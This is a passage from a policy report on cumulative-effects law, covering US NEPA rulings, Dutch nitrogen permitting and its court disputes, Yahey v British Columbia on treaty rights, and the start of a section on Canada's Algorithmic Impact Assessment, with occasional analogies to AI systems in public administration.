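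It may not last. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, point out that agencies need time to complete reviews under the new procedures and opponents need time to challenge them. Most rulings so far therefore concern documents that agencies wrote while CEQ's regulations, or their own older ones, still applied. Courts are also extending their deference to agencies. The Eighth Circuit has held that deference applies with even greater force to short environmental assessments than to full impact statements, and the short assessments were the ones that most often omitted cumulative effects. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service leave a separate housing development out of its study of a mine.

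The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear another NEPA case, which concerns the Air Force on Guam. *Seven County* does not forbid wider studies. An agency may still study the effects of other parties' dams, and under the new deference a court would probably uphold that choice. But such a study takes staff and money, and it can produce evidence against the agency's own project. Even when the law required cumulative-effects analysis, four in five of the assessments that McCold and Holman read contained none of their own.

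## Dutch nitrogen permits: a measured limit on combined pollution

NEPA only requires agencies to disclose cumulative harm, but European Union law is stricter about sites in Natura 2000, the network of natural areas that member states must protect. A government may normally approve a project that could affect one of these sites only after ruling out harm from the project in combination with others. The Netherlands applies this rule to nitrogen pollution, using a numerical limit for each habitat and a national computer model. In 2019 the rule stopped permits across much of the country.

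Nitrogen reaches Dutch natural areas mainly as ammonia from manure and as nitrogen oxides from traffic and industry. It fertilises the soil, so grasses and nettles crowd out plants that depend on poor soil, and it also makes the soil more acidic. Nearly every farm, road and building site adds a little, but few add enough on their own to ruin a heath or a bog.

### The combined-effects test in Article 6(3)

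Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive covers any plan or project that might significantly affect a protected site, alone or "in combination with" others. Raad van State (2025), an opinion from the Dutch Council of State, explains how the Netherlands applies the article. The division of the Council that advises the government wrote the opinion, and another division is the country's highest administrative court.

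The test has two steps. A developer needs no permit if objective data rule out significant effects on the site, including effects combined with those of other projects. Otherwise the developer must produce an "appropriate assessment", a study of how the project would affect the site in view of the site's conservation goals. The authority may then grant a permit only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site's natural characteristics will stay intact. Article 6(4) allows an exception for projects of overriding public interest, but only if there is no alternative and the country compensates for the damage.

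The strictness of the test depends on what "in combination" includes. Backes and Petersen (2026), in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*, explain that Dutch courts include existing activities as well as new ones. An assessor therefore has to add each project's nitrogen to what already lands on the site. Where a site already gets too much nitrogen, the courts assume that any addition may damage it unless research shows otherwise.

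### A threshold for each habitat

The critical deposition value is the amount of nitrogen deposition above which a habitat is at risk of damage. To find it, scientists first add known doses of nitrogen to plots of heath, bog or dune grassland, usually for several years, and record the dose at which the vegetation begins to change. European experts combine the results into a range for each type of ecosystem. Dutch researchers then use models of soil and vegetation to choose a value for each habitat type in the country. Above this value, the risk grows with the size and duration of the excess.

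In 2023 Dutch researchers revised the nitrogen limits for habitats after a European review had found damage at lower doses than before. The average limit fell from 19.0 to 17.7 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, about 7%. Some habitats that had been just below their old limit were now just above the new one, although no more nitrogen was landing on them.

Permits use a much smaller unit, the mol. One mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, so 17.7 kg is about 1,264 mol. The 2023 revision lowered the average limit by roughly 93 mol, whereas disputes over single projects often concern a fraction of a mol.

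The valued component here is the habitat, the indicator is nitrogen deposition and the threshold is the critical deposition value. The threshold is based on what the habitat can withstand, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how the heath used to look. Officials who take the present deposition as normal can still see that it exceeds the limit. The Dutch system therefore avoids part of the shifting-baseline problem that Nelson describes. Parliament decided how much of the nitrogen-sensitive area the country should bring below the limit, since science could not determine this. It set legal targets of 40% by 2025, 50% by 2030 and 74% by 2035.

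Since 2015, the law has required developers to calculate their own contributions with a program called AERIUS Calculator. It accounts for the size and type of the source, the weather, the terrain and the distance to the protected site. Unlike in most other cumulative regimes, every applicant uses the same program and unit, so an assessor can add the results together.

### The 2015 programme and its annulment

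The Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS) was the Dutch government's 2015 nitrogen programme. It combined measures to reduce nitrogen deposition and restore habitats with a system for permitting new sources. The government expected deposition to fall, so it allowed new projects to use up part of that reduction before it happened.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials expect nitrogen deposition on a heath to fall by 100 mol by 2030 and allow new projects to add 50 mol now. If they are right, deposition will still be 50 mol lower in 2030 than it was at the start. If the expected fall turns out to be only 30 mol, deposition will be 20 mol higher, and the new farms and roads will already have been built.

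The programme also exempted businesses from needing a permit if their deposition stayed below a limit, generally 1 mol per hectare a year. At most, they had to notify the authorities. A few thousand farms and other businesses started or expanded under this exemption, and the Dutch call them PAS notifiers.

Environmental groups challenged the programme, and the Dutch court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. On 7 November 2018, the EU court accepted that a country could assess deposition for a whole programme in advance, but ruled that an authority could not rely on a measure's future benefits if they were still uncertain at the time of the assessment. According to Raad van State's summary of the resulting case law, a government may exempt small sources only if it has first assessed all the deposition they will cause together. Any protective measures it relies on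 must already be in place, and their benefits must be certain.

On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, acting as a court, ruled that the programme did not meet these conditions and could not serve as a basis for permits. The press reported at the time that about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects were in doubt. The PAS notifiers lost their exemption although they had followed the rules, and many have since operated without a valid permit. In February 2026 an appeals court held that the State had acted unlawfully towards them and might owe damages, according to a motion in the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

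The EU court ruled that the government could count a nitrogen reduction only when it was certain. A ministry might easily repeat the PAS's mistake in a strategic assessment of AI in public services. It could approve twenty systems now because it intended to retrain staff later, and the retraining might never happen.

### The Porthos rulings

In 2021 the government tried a narrower exemption for building work. Construction is temporary and each site emits little, so developers no longer had to count nitrogen from the building phase when they applied for a permit. An environmental group challenged the exemption in a case against Porthos, a project to capture carbon dioxide in the port of Rotterdam and store it under the North Sea.

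The Council of State struck down the construction exemption on 2 November 2022. The government had again relied on measures that it had not yet carried out or whose benefits were uncertain, and sites that each emitted little could still cause harm together. Developers once again had to calculate the nitrogen from construction.

Porthos itself could go ahead because, on 16 August 2023, the Council accepted the project's own ecological study, which showed that its small, temporary deposition would not damage the sites. So a project can add nitrogen to an overloaded site if someone has examined that site and ruled out harm. The government had failed because it wanted to rule out harm for all building work at once, without examining particular sites.

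The Council has since become stricter about offsetting. A developer replacing a cattle shed with houses could previously subtract the shed's emissions at the preliminary test, and often needed no permit. In December 2024 the Council ruled that this subtraction belongs in the full assessment. According to Gemeente.nu's *Ook bij bestemmingsplannen verandert de aanpak van intern salderen*, it later extended the rule to zoning plans. A town must now ensure that the old shed closes and that nature does not already need the reduction to recover. Rijswijk, a town near The Hague, met these conditions for a plan that includes 1,000 homes.

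### The Hague order and the appeal

Article 6(3) covers new plans and projects, so it does little about farms and roads that already have valid permits, even where they cause most of the excess nitrogen. Other parts of Article 6 require countries to keep habitats from deteriorating and to restore them. Greenpeace sued the Dutch State in civil court for failing to do enough.

On 22 January 2025, the district court in The Hague ordered the State to meet its own statutory target for 2030 (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2025). By the end of 2030, nitrogen deposition must be below the critical deposition value on half the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature, and the State must prioritise the most vulnerable habitats. If it fails, it must pay a penalty of €10 million. The court made the order binding immediately, even during an appeal.

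The judges thought existing policy was unlikely to be enough. Meijer (2025), in *Dutch court orders government to cut nitrogen emissions*, reports that the previous government set reduction targets in 2022 of up to 70% for some areas. Its successor largely scrapped the policies meant to achieve them after farmers argued that those policies were poorly conceived and unfair.

The State appealed, as did Stichting Stikstofclaim, a foundation that had joined the State's side. In a letter to parliament, the agriculture minister, Wiersma (2025), acknowledged that the order still applied and said that a ruling was expected during 2026. According to Greenpeace Nederland's *De Natuurzaak in hoger beroep* (2026), Greenpeace then filed its own objections and asked for protection of more habitats. The case was still pending on 4 November 2026, when Nieuwe Oogst's *Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen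 Greenpeace niet sterker* (2026) reported that Greenpeace did not expect the government's latest plans to help the State.

The government had sent those plans to parliament the day before. *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) describes a bill that would replace the targets based on critical deposition values with emission targets for farming, industry and transport. Each sector would have to meet its targets by 2035, with a first check in early 2028. The plans also include stricter rules in zones around vulnerable nature.

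The government argues that critical deposition values change, as they did in 2023, and that a farmer can control how much nitrogen leaves the shed but not how much lands on a heath. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness. But a tonne of ammonia released next to a bog does more damage there than a tonne released 50 km away, so a national emissions total can't show whether any particular bog is safe. The zones would partly address this, but the bill would still change the indicator from the load on the habitat to the polluters' emissions, which are easier to manage but less directly tied to the habitat the law protects.

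Greenpeace Nederland welcomed the zones when the government announced its package in June 2026, but objected in *Reactie Greenpeace op de stikstofpakket van het kabinet* that the package in effect postponed compliance with the judgment by five years and abolished the statutory targets. Under the bill, the country would still have its duties under the Habitats Directive, which parliament cannot repeal.

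### The smallest deposition that counts

AERIUS Calculator currently treats any contribution below 0.005 mol per hectare a year as zero. That is 0.07 grams of nitrogen spread over 10,000 square metres. Farmers and builders find it absurd that a permit can depend on so little. In 2020, an official committee on nitrogen measurement acknowledged that the model's uncertainty was far greater than 0.005 mol, but defended the threshold because many small emissions could otherwise add up to a large increase.

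In March 2025 the government proposed raising the floor 200-fold, to 1 mol. Its announcement, *Rekenkundige ondergrens voor juridische toets naar Raad van State* (Rijksoverheid, 2025), called it unjust to hold businesses responsible for deposition that no one could reliably trace to them. The proposal relied on an expert opinion by Arthur Petersen, a professor at University College London. Petersen estimated that the smallest deposition instruments could detect was around 10 mol, and set the floor at a tenth of that to be safe. He argued that below 1 mol nobody can tell a contribution from zero with enough certainty or establish that a particular source caused it.

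This use of causation resembles the US Supreme Court's in *Seven County* and has the same weakness when assessing combined effects. An assessor may be unable to tell which of a hundred farms produced the nitrogen on a patch of heath, but the heath still receives nitrogen from all of them.

The Raad van State (Council of State) made a similar point in its opinion of May 2025. Deposition that instruments cannot measure still exists, and a model can estimate it. Doubling emissions doubles deposition, with about the same relative uncertainty for small and large sources. Ignoring small contributions therefore always makes the total too low. A limit based on detection would also change whenever someone built a better instrument. The Council's advisers noted that scientists disagreed about Petersen's opinion, and that a 2024 study by the research institute TNO and the University of Amsterdam had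 found no basis in atmospheric science for any specific floor.

The advisers also warned that a court might see the floor as an exemption rather than a scientific limit. A *calculation floor* is supposed to follow from what can be reliably established with the model, whereas an exemption is a policy choice that the government may make only after assessing everything it exempts. The proposed floor of 1 mol was the same as the general exemption limit in the annulled 2015 programme. The advisers concluded that the floor carried considerable legal risk and that the government should first secure a robust package of measures to restore nature.

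The Economisch Instituut voor de Bouw, a research institute for the construction industry, disputed this in *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025), which called the Council's reasoning very vulnerable and inconsistent and said it left out important points. Supporters of a higher floor can also cite an April 2023 precedent, in which the Council of State, acting as a court, allowed AERIUS Calculator to ignore deposition more than 25 km from a source. That limit also leaves real nitrogen uncounted. The Senate motion also cites a German ruling. German authorities commonly use a cut-off of 0.3 kg per hectare a year, or about 21 mol.

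By January 2026 the government was considering a different version, in which the program would round its results to whole mols, so anything below 0.5 mol would become zero. That June, Boomsma claimed in a parliamentary motion that there was broad scientific agreement for the 0.5 mol figure (*Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s.*, 2026).

The table compares these floors. Its last column shows how many sources, each just below the floor, would together add 1 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year.

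| Floor (mol per hectare a year) | Weight of nitrogen | Status | Sources needed to add 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.07 g | In force in the Netherlands | About 14,300 |
| 0.5 | 7 g | Dutch proposal under consideration in 2026 | About 143 |
| 1 | 14 g | Dutch proposal of 2025 | About 71 |
| 21 | 300 g | German cut-off | 3 or 4 |

At the present floor, a heath would need thousands of uncounted sources before the error mattered. At a floor of 0.5 mol, 143 sources could add a kilogram of nitrogen, almost 6% of the average critical deposition value, and there could plausibly be that many farms and building sites within 25 km. The assessor could not find the extra kilogram in the permit calculations, because the program would have produced a zero for each source, which Backes and Petersen point out leaves no numbers to add up. Businesses below the floor would not have to notify anyone either,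 so officials could not count them.

An impact study for the provinces predicted little effect on average deposition and none on the forecasts for 2030, but significant local increases. These would come mainly from livestock farms that already hold rights to keep more animals but have not used them because of the nitrogen rules. The national average would not show these increases, because the extra nitrogen would land on particular sites, possibly including some of the most vulnerable.

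Backes and Petersen consider two rulings conceivable. A court could decide that no one can attribute such small amounts of nitrogen to a source, so Article 6(3) does not require anyone to count them. The State would then have to deal with the extra nitrogen under its general duty to prevent deterioration. Or the court could ask whether the authority has excluded extra deposition, find that it has not, and reject the floor. Their main point is that a judge will ask which method best excludes harm to the site, rather than which best links a source to its deposition.

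They assume for the sake of argument that scientists broadly agree on the 0.5 mol figure, though that is the point in dispute. Still, even Petersen, who wrote the scientific case for a higher floor, accepts that it may fail in court without further protection. He and Backes, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, recommend tying the floor to measures that prevent local increases, such as a binding emission ceiling for livestock farms. They consider voluntary buyouts too uncertain.

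The government has adopted much of this advice. It plans to introduce a higher floor on 1 July 2027, provided that parliament has settled the targets and that rules to prevent regional increases are in force. ANP's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that the minister also wants to stop large numbers of small projects from being approved one after another. He expects the conditions to remove the legal risk, but some legal experts expect the courts to reject the floor as they did the 2015 exemption.

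An exemption for small sources can work alongside a limit on total pollution, as long as someone counts what the exempt sources add. A government that exempted small AI systems from assessment would likewise need at least a register of those systems and a cap on the total number of decisions they could take over.

### Results and costs

Nitrogen deposition in the Netherlands has fallen by well over a third since 1990, but most of the drop came before about 2010, and progress since then has been slow. Cleaner engines and power stations, and rules on how farmers store and spread manure, explain much of the decline. The permit rulings came too late to have caused most of it.

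More recent figures show a modest fall in nitrogen from livestock. ANP's *Stikstofuitstoot door mest net iets onder nieuw plafond* (2026) reports that Dutch farm animals excreted almost 440 million kg of nitrogen in 2025, nearly 12% less than in 2015. Deposition may not have fallen by the same proportion, because the amount that escapes into the air also depends on housing and manure handling. The reduction also followed agreements with the European Commission about manure, so it isn't clear how much the nitrogen rulings contributed.

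The Netherlands missed its statutory target for 2025. According to Backes and Petersen, the policies in place at the start of 2026 would leave it far short of the 2030 target too. The new government had more ambitious plans to cut ammonia from farming by 42 to 46% from 2019 levels by 2035. Welingelichte Kringen's *Coalitie haalt haar eigen stikstofdoelen niet, denken planbureaus* reports that the official planning bureaus called these plans a bigger step than earlier ones but calculated that the coalition would still miss its own goals.

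Meijer reports that courts routinely blocked major construction projects and that plans to buy out livestock farmers led to mass protests. The government has set aside €20 billion for its new approach, much of it for farmers who want to change their methods, move or stop farming. The €10 million penalty in the Greenpeace case is 0.05% of that sum, so it can hardly be the State's main reason to comply. The lack of permits puts more pressure on the government, because builders and farmers want them.

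That pressure disadvantages newcomers. Under Article 6(3), a young farmer or a housing developer may have to prove that a fraction of a mol of nitrogen is harmless, while an established farm nearby continues to emit thousands of times as much under an old permit. Environmental groups have responded by asking provinces to withdraw existing permits, and Backes and Petersen think provinces will find it hard to refuse unless they can present a plan to stop the deterioration. A strict test for each new source can keep an overloaded site from getting worse, but only cuts by existing emitters can bring it back below the limit. Dutch governments put off those cuts for years, and the sites stayed overloaded even as new permits stopped.

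## Yahey v British Columbia: many permits and the loss of a way of life

The Dutch nitrogen limits protect plants and soils, but a Canadian court has applied the idea of cumulative harm to a people's way of life. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, ruled that the province had broken a treaty by approving industrial projects one at a time over several decades. Together, the projects had left the Blueberry River First Nations without enough suitable land to hunt, fish and trap as part of their way of life. Burke noted that earlier treaty cases had each dealt with a single approval or a particular rule.

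Blueberry River is a mainly Dane-zaa community in the northeast of the province. Its claim covered 38,000 square kilometres over a large gas basin, an area slightly smaller than Switzerland. Industry followed the Alaska Highway, which was built through the territory in the 1940s, and the province has since approved gas wells, pipelines, logging, mines, farm clearing and hydroelectric works there. Giltrow (2022), the community's lawyer, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that the community had been raising the alarm for more than 20 years. Burke found, more cautiously, that the province had known of the community's concerns for at least a decade.

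### The promise in Treaty 8

The Crown and several Indigenous peoples signed Treaty 8 in 1899, and Blueberry River's ancestors joined it in 1900. The treaty gives them the right to pursue their "usual vocations" of hunting, trapping and fishing, except on land the government has "taken up" for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes. The Crown's negotiators also promised orally that people would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never entered into it.

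These two terms came into conflict as industry grew. A well site or a logged patch takes up little land, but the treaty sets no limit on the total. Burke held that the province's power to take up land was "not infinite", because an unlimited power could eventually cancel the right to hunt. She cited an Alberta appeal judge, who had called the promise "easy to fulfill initially but difficult to keep as time goes on".

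Blueberry River sued in March 2015 and first asked the court to stop the sale of licences to log about 17 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the claim area, until the trial. The judge refused and said that if the community wanted a general hold on industry, it should ask for one openly. The next year it asked for a much broader halt, but Burke refused. She accepted that the community had shown irreparable harm, but thought the overall balance favoured the province until a trial could test the evidence. The trial lasted 160 days and judgment came in June 2021, so the province could keep issuing permits for the six years the case was pending.

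### How much loss breaks the treaty

The province relied on *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2005), in which the Supreme Court of Canada said that a First Nation could sue if "no meaningful right to hunt" remained in its traditional territory. Blueberry River's members still hunted and fished, so the province argued that it had not broken the treaty. Blueberry River replied that the province was "counting up from nothing". The First Nation wanted the court to start with what the treaty had promised and ask how much was gone.

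The Supreme Court of British Columbia placed the earlier rulings on a spectrum. At one end, any interference with hunting breaches the treaty. Justice Burke rejected this reading because the treaty itself lets the government take up land. At the other end, interference breaches the treaty only once the right has effectively disappeared. She rejected this too, partly because *Mikisew* was really about the government's duty to consult, and partly because courts that had to wait until a community had lost its way of life would have little left to remedy.

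Burke chose a test between the two. A court should ask whether the rights have been "significantly or meaningfully diminished", viewed within the way of life they belong to. Unlike the Dutch limit for each habitat, this threshold has no number, so a court can consider losses that can't be measured, but an official deciding on the next permit can't calculate whether it will exceed the threshold. She concluded that Blueberry River had reached the "tipping point", but didn't attribute this to any particular project.

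The province also argued that people hunted to survive in the 1960s and 1970s but now hunt for cultural reasons and when they have time. Burke thought the province was looking at the right only from its own side and ignoring the evidence that hunting was part of a whole way of life. Once an AI system decides benefit claims, a manager could similarly argue that the office no longer depends on its caseworkers' skill, so losing that skill does little harm.

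### A baseline without a complete record

Nobody had mapped Blueberry River's hunting grounds in 1900 or kept a continuous count of its moose, so the court had to reconstruct the baseline from partial sources. Each side's choice of baseline tended to favour its own case.

One dispute was over which area to measure the loss against. The province pointed out that the ancestors of the Dane-zaa had ranged over some 194,000 square kilometres, about five times the claim area, and argued that members could hunt elsewhere. The governments in *Mikisew* had similarly argued that a road would take up only 23 of the 840,000 square kilometres covered by Treaty 8, or about 0.003%. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this comparison because even a small piece of land matters a great deal if it contains a family's hunting ground.

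Burke worked out the extent of the community's own territory from historical and anthropological evidence and from members' testimony. Hugh Brody, an expert witness, had studied how people in the area lived and hunted in the late 1970s and 1980s. Two elders remembered the 1960s and 1970s and what older relatives had told them about earlier times. The province had drawn a map of the area where it consulted Blueberry River most fully. Because it had accepted in letters that the community's ancestors used this area, Burke held the province to that map.

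The evidence showed that hunting patterns had changed twice. In 1900 families moved with the seasons over most of the claim area and beyond. Later in the century they hunted mainly within a day's trip of their reserve, around the Beatton River. More recently, development there had pushed them to the edges of the territory, such as Pink Mountain. The older evidence showed that members were travelling further because they could no longer hunt properly near home. An assessor who counted only recent hunting trips might have concluded that the practice was healthy.

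The treaty also helped establish a baseline, because it promised that people could go on hunting as freely as before. The court therefore did not need an exact count of trips or animals in 1900. It did not treat every change after that as a loss, because both sides had expected some settlement.

Moose numbers raised a similar problem. In its closing argument, the province suggested that wolf control and other measures had kept the herds artificially large between the 1950s and the 1990s, and that the herds were now returning to a natural level. If so, most of the decline would not count in the assessment. Burke was not persuaded, because the province had not put the theory to any witness and wolf control had ended at least ten years before members noticed fewer moose. The hunting restrictions that had supposedly increased the herds also began only in 1996.

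The size of the decline is still uncertain. In one central district, a 2019 survey found moose density 65% lower than in 2006, but the 2006 survey had used a mixture of methods. Compared with a 1998 survey that used similar methods to the recent ones, the decline was 35%. If both figures were right, moose density would have nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, so 35% is probably the safer estimate, though that is still a large loss for people who depend on moose.

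### Maps of disturbed land

In 2016 Blueberry River gave the province an atlas of industrial disturbance in Blueberry River's territory. Almost all of the atlas's data came from the province. The atlas measured the land that roads, pipelines, logging and farms occupied, then added a strip, or buffer, around each of them. A group of provincial officials, First Nations and companies later oversaw a second dataset, finished in 2018. The table gives the results that the Supreme Court of British Columbia accepted.

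| What the map counted | 2016 atlas | 2018 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Land within 250 metres of a disturbance | 73% | 85% |
| Land within 500 metres of a disturbance | 84% | 91% |

In the atlas, the physical footprint covers only 13% of the claim area, so most of the 73% comes from the buffer. A buffer makes sense because animals avoid roads and hunters can't safely shoot near gas equipment, but someone has to choose its width. The mapping expert who checked the atlas could not say whether 250 or 500 metres was right. A wildlife expert for Blueberry River supported a one-kilometre buffer around roads when studying moose, so 250 metres was not an extreme choice.

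The rise from 73% to 85% is harder to interpret because the second dataset included communities, trails and recreation sites that the atlas had left out. Burke acknowledged that this might explain part of the difference, yet her later summary says that disturbance "had increased" to 85% by 2018. Both figures show a heavily disturbed territory, but they don't reliably measure how fast it was changing.

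The province objected that the maps included some wells and pipelines that companies had permission to build but had not built. It also called an expert, Ann Blyth, to recheck the oil and gas data. The first analysis had divided the claim area into squares five kilometres wide and found some oil or gas feature in 91% of them. Blyth used smaller squares and found features in 56%. She agreed in court that both results were correct. A larger square is more likely to contain a feature, so the percentage depends on the size of the squares as well as on how much development is on the land.

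There was a numerical threshold for caribou but not for hunting. The federal environment department advised leaving at least 65% of a herd's range undisturbed, which gives the herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79% to 93% of one herd's range within the claim area was already disturbed.

### Proving what caused the decline

More disturbance did not always mean fewer moose. Moose numbers were stable or rising in some heavily developed districts in the south, where farms and towns seem to keep wolves and bears away. They had fallen in a mountainous district with little industry, after the government stopped controlling predators. The province argued that these exceptions undermined any link between industry and the decline in moose.

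Burke accepted Blueberry River's answer that those districts were too different from the forests at the centre of its territory, where moose need old trees for shelter in winter. She found that human disturbance, including industry, was the likely cause of the decline there. A civil court need only find that a cause is more likely than not, and she did not have to decide that industry was the only cause. She added that the law on causation in cumulative claims was still developing and that the parties had not fully argued it.

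The court also did not have to trace each lost moose to a particular road or permit. Tracing mattered less than in the Dutch dispute over tiny nitrogen sources because the same government had authorised all the industries at issue. Blueberry River had to show that the permits had together caused harm, but not how much each company had contributed.

### What members' testimony added

The Supreme Court of British Columbia relied largely on seven members of the community for evidence of what had happened to their way of life, because maps and surveys could show only that the land had changed. Wayne Yahey had returned to his family's trapline to find it almost entirely cleared, and he could see from one end to the other. Raymond Appaw could no longer fish for suckers in Charlie Lake because of pollution. Others described the smell of sour gas and the drone of compressors, and said they had lost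 the places where they used to gather medicinal plants.

The province listed occasions from the same testimony when members had successfully hunted, fished or trapped. When the chief said that people had lost peaceful enjoyment of 80% of the Yahey trapline, the province replied that they must still have it on the other 20%. Burke refused to decide the case by counting such instances. Many of the hunting and fishing trips had taken place outside the core of the territory, and she thought members' persistence showed how much these activities meant to them.

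Blueberry River also stood to lose knowledge. Burke found that its way of life needed a fairly stable environment, because what people know about where to hunt and fish stops being useful if the places change. A hunter can be as skilled as ever but unable to teach a grandchild where to find moose in a valley that no longer has any. Most measures of practice would not show this loss until the next generation grew up.

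The weakest evidence concerned that next generation. The province said that young people were less interested in hunting and that many adults had jobs. Burke had a good answer about jobs, which was that Brody had found people already doing paid work when he studied them, and they hunted in the evenings and at weekends. Her answer about young people relied on one elder, who thought they were losing hope after watching relatives search for animals and find none, and one young man, who said hunting mattered deeply to him. Her explanation is plausible, but seven witnesses can't show how many young people gave up hunting for that reason. A survey of the whole community, repeated over several years, would have been stronger evidence.

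### A permit system with nobody responsible for the total

The province defended its permit system mainly by arguing that it consulted Blueberry River about individual projects and tried to reduce their effects. Burke replied that this could protect the treaty only if the consultations could address cumulative effects, and she found that they could not. Each consultation could be adequate for its own project and still overlook the cumulative loss, like the short assessments in the caseworker example.

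One branch of government sold companies the rights to oil and gas, and a separate commission issued permits for the wells. The branch did not think its sales affected treaty rights, and Burke found a disconnect between the two offices. Since the late 1990s, the province had also zoned the core of the territory for intensive development, which encouraged companies to concentrate their projects where members hunted most. The province had a policy framework for cumulative effects, but it lacked thresholds and created no new legal requirements.

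Until the joint dataset of 2018, even basic information was hard to combine because government departments stored their records separately. Someone trying to count the roads in the northeast could miss some and count others twice. Blueberry River had tried to fill this gap with its atlas in 2016, but the province did little more than acknowledge receiving it. Canadian law requires governments to act honourably towards Indigenous peoples, and Burke held that the province had not done so. She ruled that it could not put off its answer to the atlas until the trial.

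In Nelson's terms, the province lacked coordination more than information. Its officials had much of the data needed to see the problem, but they kept approving projects without any enforceable way to act on their combined effects.

### The remedy and the 2023 agreement

Burke declared that the province had broken the treaty and infringed Blueberry River's rights. She also declared that it could not keep approving activities that did so without justification, and that both sides must negotiate "timely enforceable mechanisms" to assess and manage cumulative effects. She suspended the ban on these approvals for six months to give them time to negotiate. Blueberry River had also asked for a permanent injunction, but Burke thought declarations would leave the government more freedom to design a solution.

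This goes far beyond NEPA's duty to disclose, because Canada's constitution protects treaty rights. A government may still infringe a treaty right if it can justify doing so. The province did not argue justification at trial, so the judgment doesn't show whether that defence would have succeeded.

British Columbia and Blueberry River First Nations announced an agreement on 18 January 2023. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC's changing regulatory landscape*, it limits new disturbance from oil and gas in the claim area to 750 hectares while the parties work out more detailed plans. *B.C. government, Blueberry River First Nations reach land management agreement*, a news report, describes this as a yearly limit and adds that some areas are closed to new disturbance. The province's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) gives the cap legal force and defines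 it as either "area-based or linear", so officials can limit the length of roads and pipelines as well as the land they occupy.

That option is important because a long, thin disturbance affects much more land than it covers. For example, 750 hectares is about 0.02% of the claim area, but it is enough for 750 km of road ten metres wide, and the land within 250 metres of such a road would be about 1% of the claim area. Companies could therefore use the same allowance and do very different amounts of harm.

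The agreement also includes a C$200 million fund, open to other contributors, to repair old damage. Fasken's *BC Agreement with Blueberry River and Other Nations Reopen Land to Development* (2023) reports that companies may deduct some restoration spending from the royalties they owe. Blueberry River receives a further C$87.5 million and a share of oil and gas revenue. Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* says the fund is meant to restore the land by June 2025. The news report says only that the fund would be in place by 2025, which is much more realistic because an old forest can't grow back in two years.

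Unlike the Dutch permit rules, the agreement deals with existing damage as well as new projects. It also gives the province a numerical limit to apply to new permits, which Burke's test did not. But under a cap of 750 hectares a year, the total disturbed area can still grow unless restoration keeps pace. TDS Law's *Blueberry River First Nation and British Columbia Sign Implementation Agreement* describes the limits on development as lasting until a system for managing cumulative effects is ready, so the most important part of the agreement was still to come. Because these descriptions cover commitments rather than results, an assessor judging whether the agreement has worked would need yearly figures for new disturbance and restored land, and ideally evidence that members were hunting near home again.

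### Other claims, and what this one depended on

BC Energy Regulator's *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop* notes that seven other First Nations in the province have Treaty 8 rights and share the treaty territory with Blueberry River, so limits agreed with one community can affect the others. Two days after the Blueberry River agreement, the province announced that it had reached a consensus with four of them on land and resource planning. MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement* argues that other First Nations and provincial governments could settle cumulative-effects claims in the same way, without a trial.

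The Fort McKay First Nation in Alberta had already raised the problem in a dispute over an oil company's project. In 2019 an Alberta appeal judge said the *Mikisew* test required decision-makers to consider past development, but still to ask whether the current project would be the one to leave no meaningful right. Burke did not require Blueberry River to identify such a project, which makes her approach more useful to a community that has suffered many small losses.

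Blueberry River's claim depended on circumstances that are uncommon elsewhere. The people who had suffered the loss belonged to an identifiable community that could go to court together and whose members could describe what had changed. A written treaty, backed by promises that the courts recognised, set out what the government owed them and supplied much of the baseline. One government was answerable for the permits, so the community could sue it over their combined effect. Workers or citizens who lose the ability to make decisions without AI may have no comparable group to bring a claim, and ministries have seldom promised in writing that their staff will stay competent.

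## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: reviewing one AI system at a time

Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to assess most new automated systems before using them to make decisions about people, though the government has not promised to keep its staff competent. Departments do this with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored online questionnaire. Several researchers had already proposed reviews of this kind, modeled on the environmental impact statement.

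### What the proposals took from environmental law

The legal scholar A. Michael Froomkin compared mass surveillance to pollution in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), because much of the harm falls on people other than those who collect the data. He proposed that anyone planning to monitor a public place should first publish a notice of the likely effects on privacy, much as an agency publishes an impact statement before it builds a road.

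Andrew Selbst, also a legal scholar, applied the model to police software in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). He proposed that police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before choosing a system to predict crime. The statement would compare how well the available options worked and how much each might discriminate, following NEPA's requirement to study alternatives.

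Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, set out a fuller procedure in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). Public agencies would assess their own systems, tell the public about them, invite comments, and give outside researchers access. People affected by a system would get a way to challenge it. The proposal covered existing systems as well as planned ones, so it would have given researchers studying combined effects a starting list.

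*The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) gives several reasons why the environmental model appealed to scholars and regulators. Harm from AI often falls on society as a whole, and it is difficult to measure or trace to a cause. Some of it is only a risk of future harm, which is hard to sue over. The same reasons would justify studying the combined effects of many systems, but Canada adopted the advance review and the duty to publish without requiring that study.

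### Who has to complete an assessment

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another official named by the department's head, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government most recently amended the Directive on 24 June 2025 and added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts to the assessment questionnaire.

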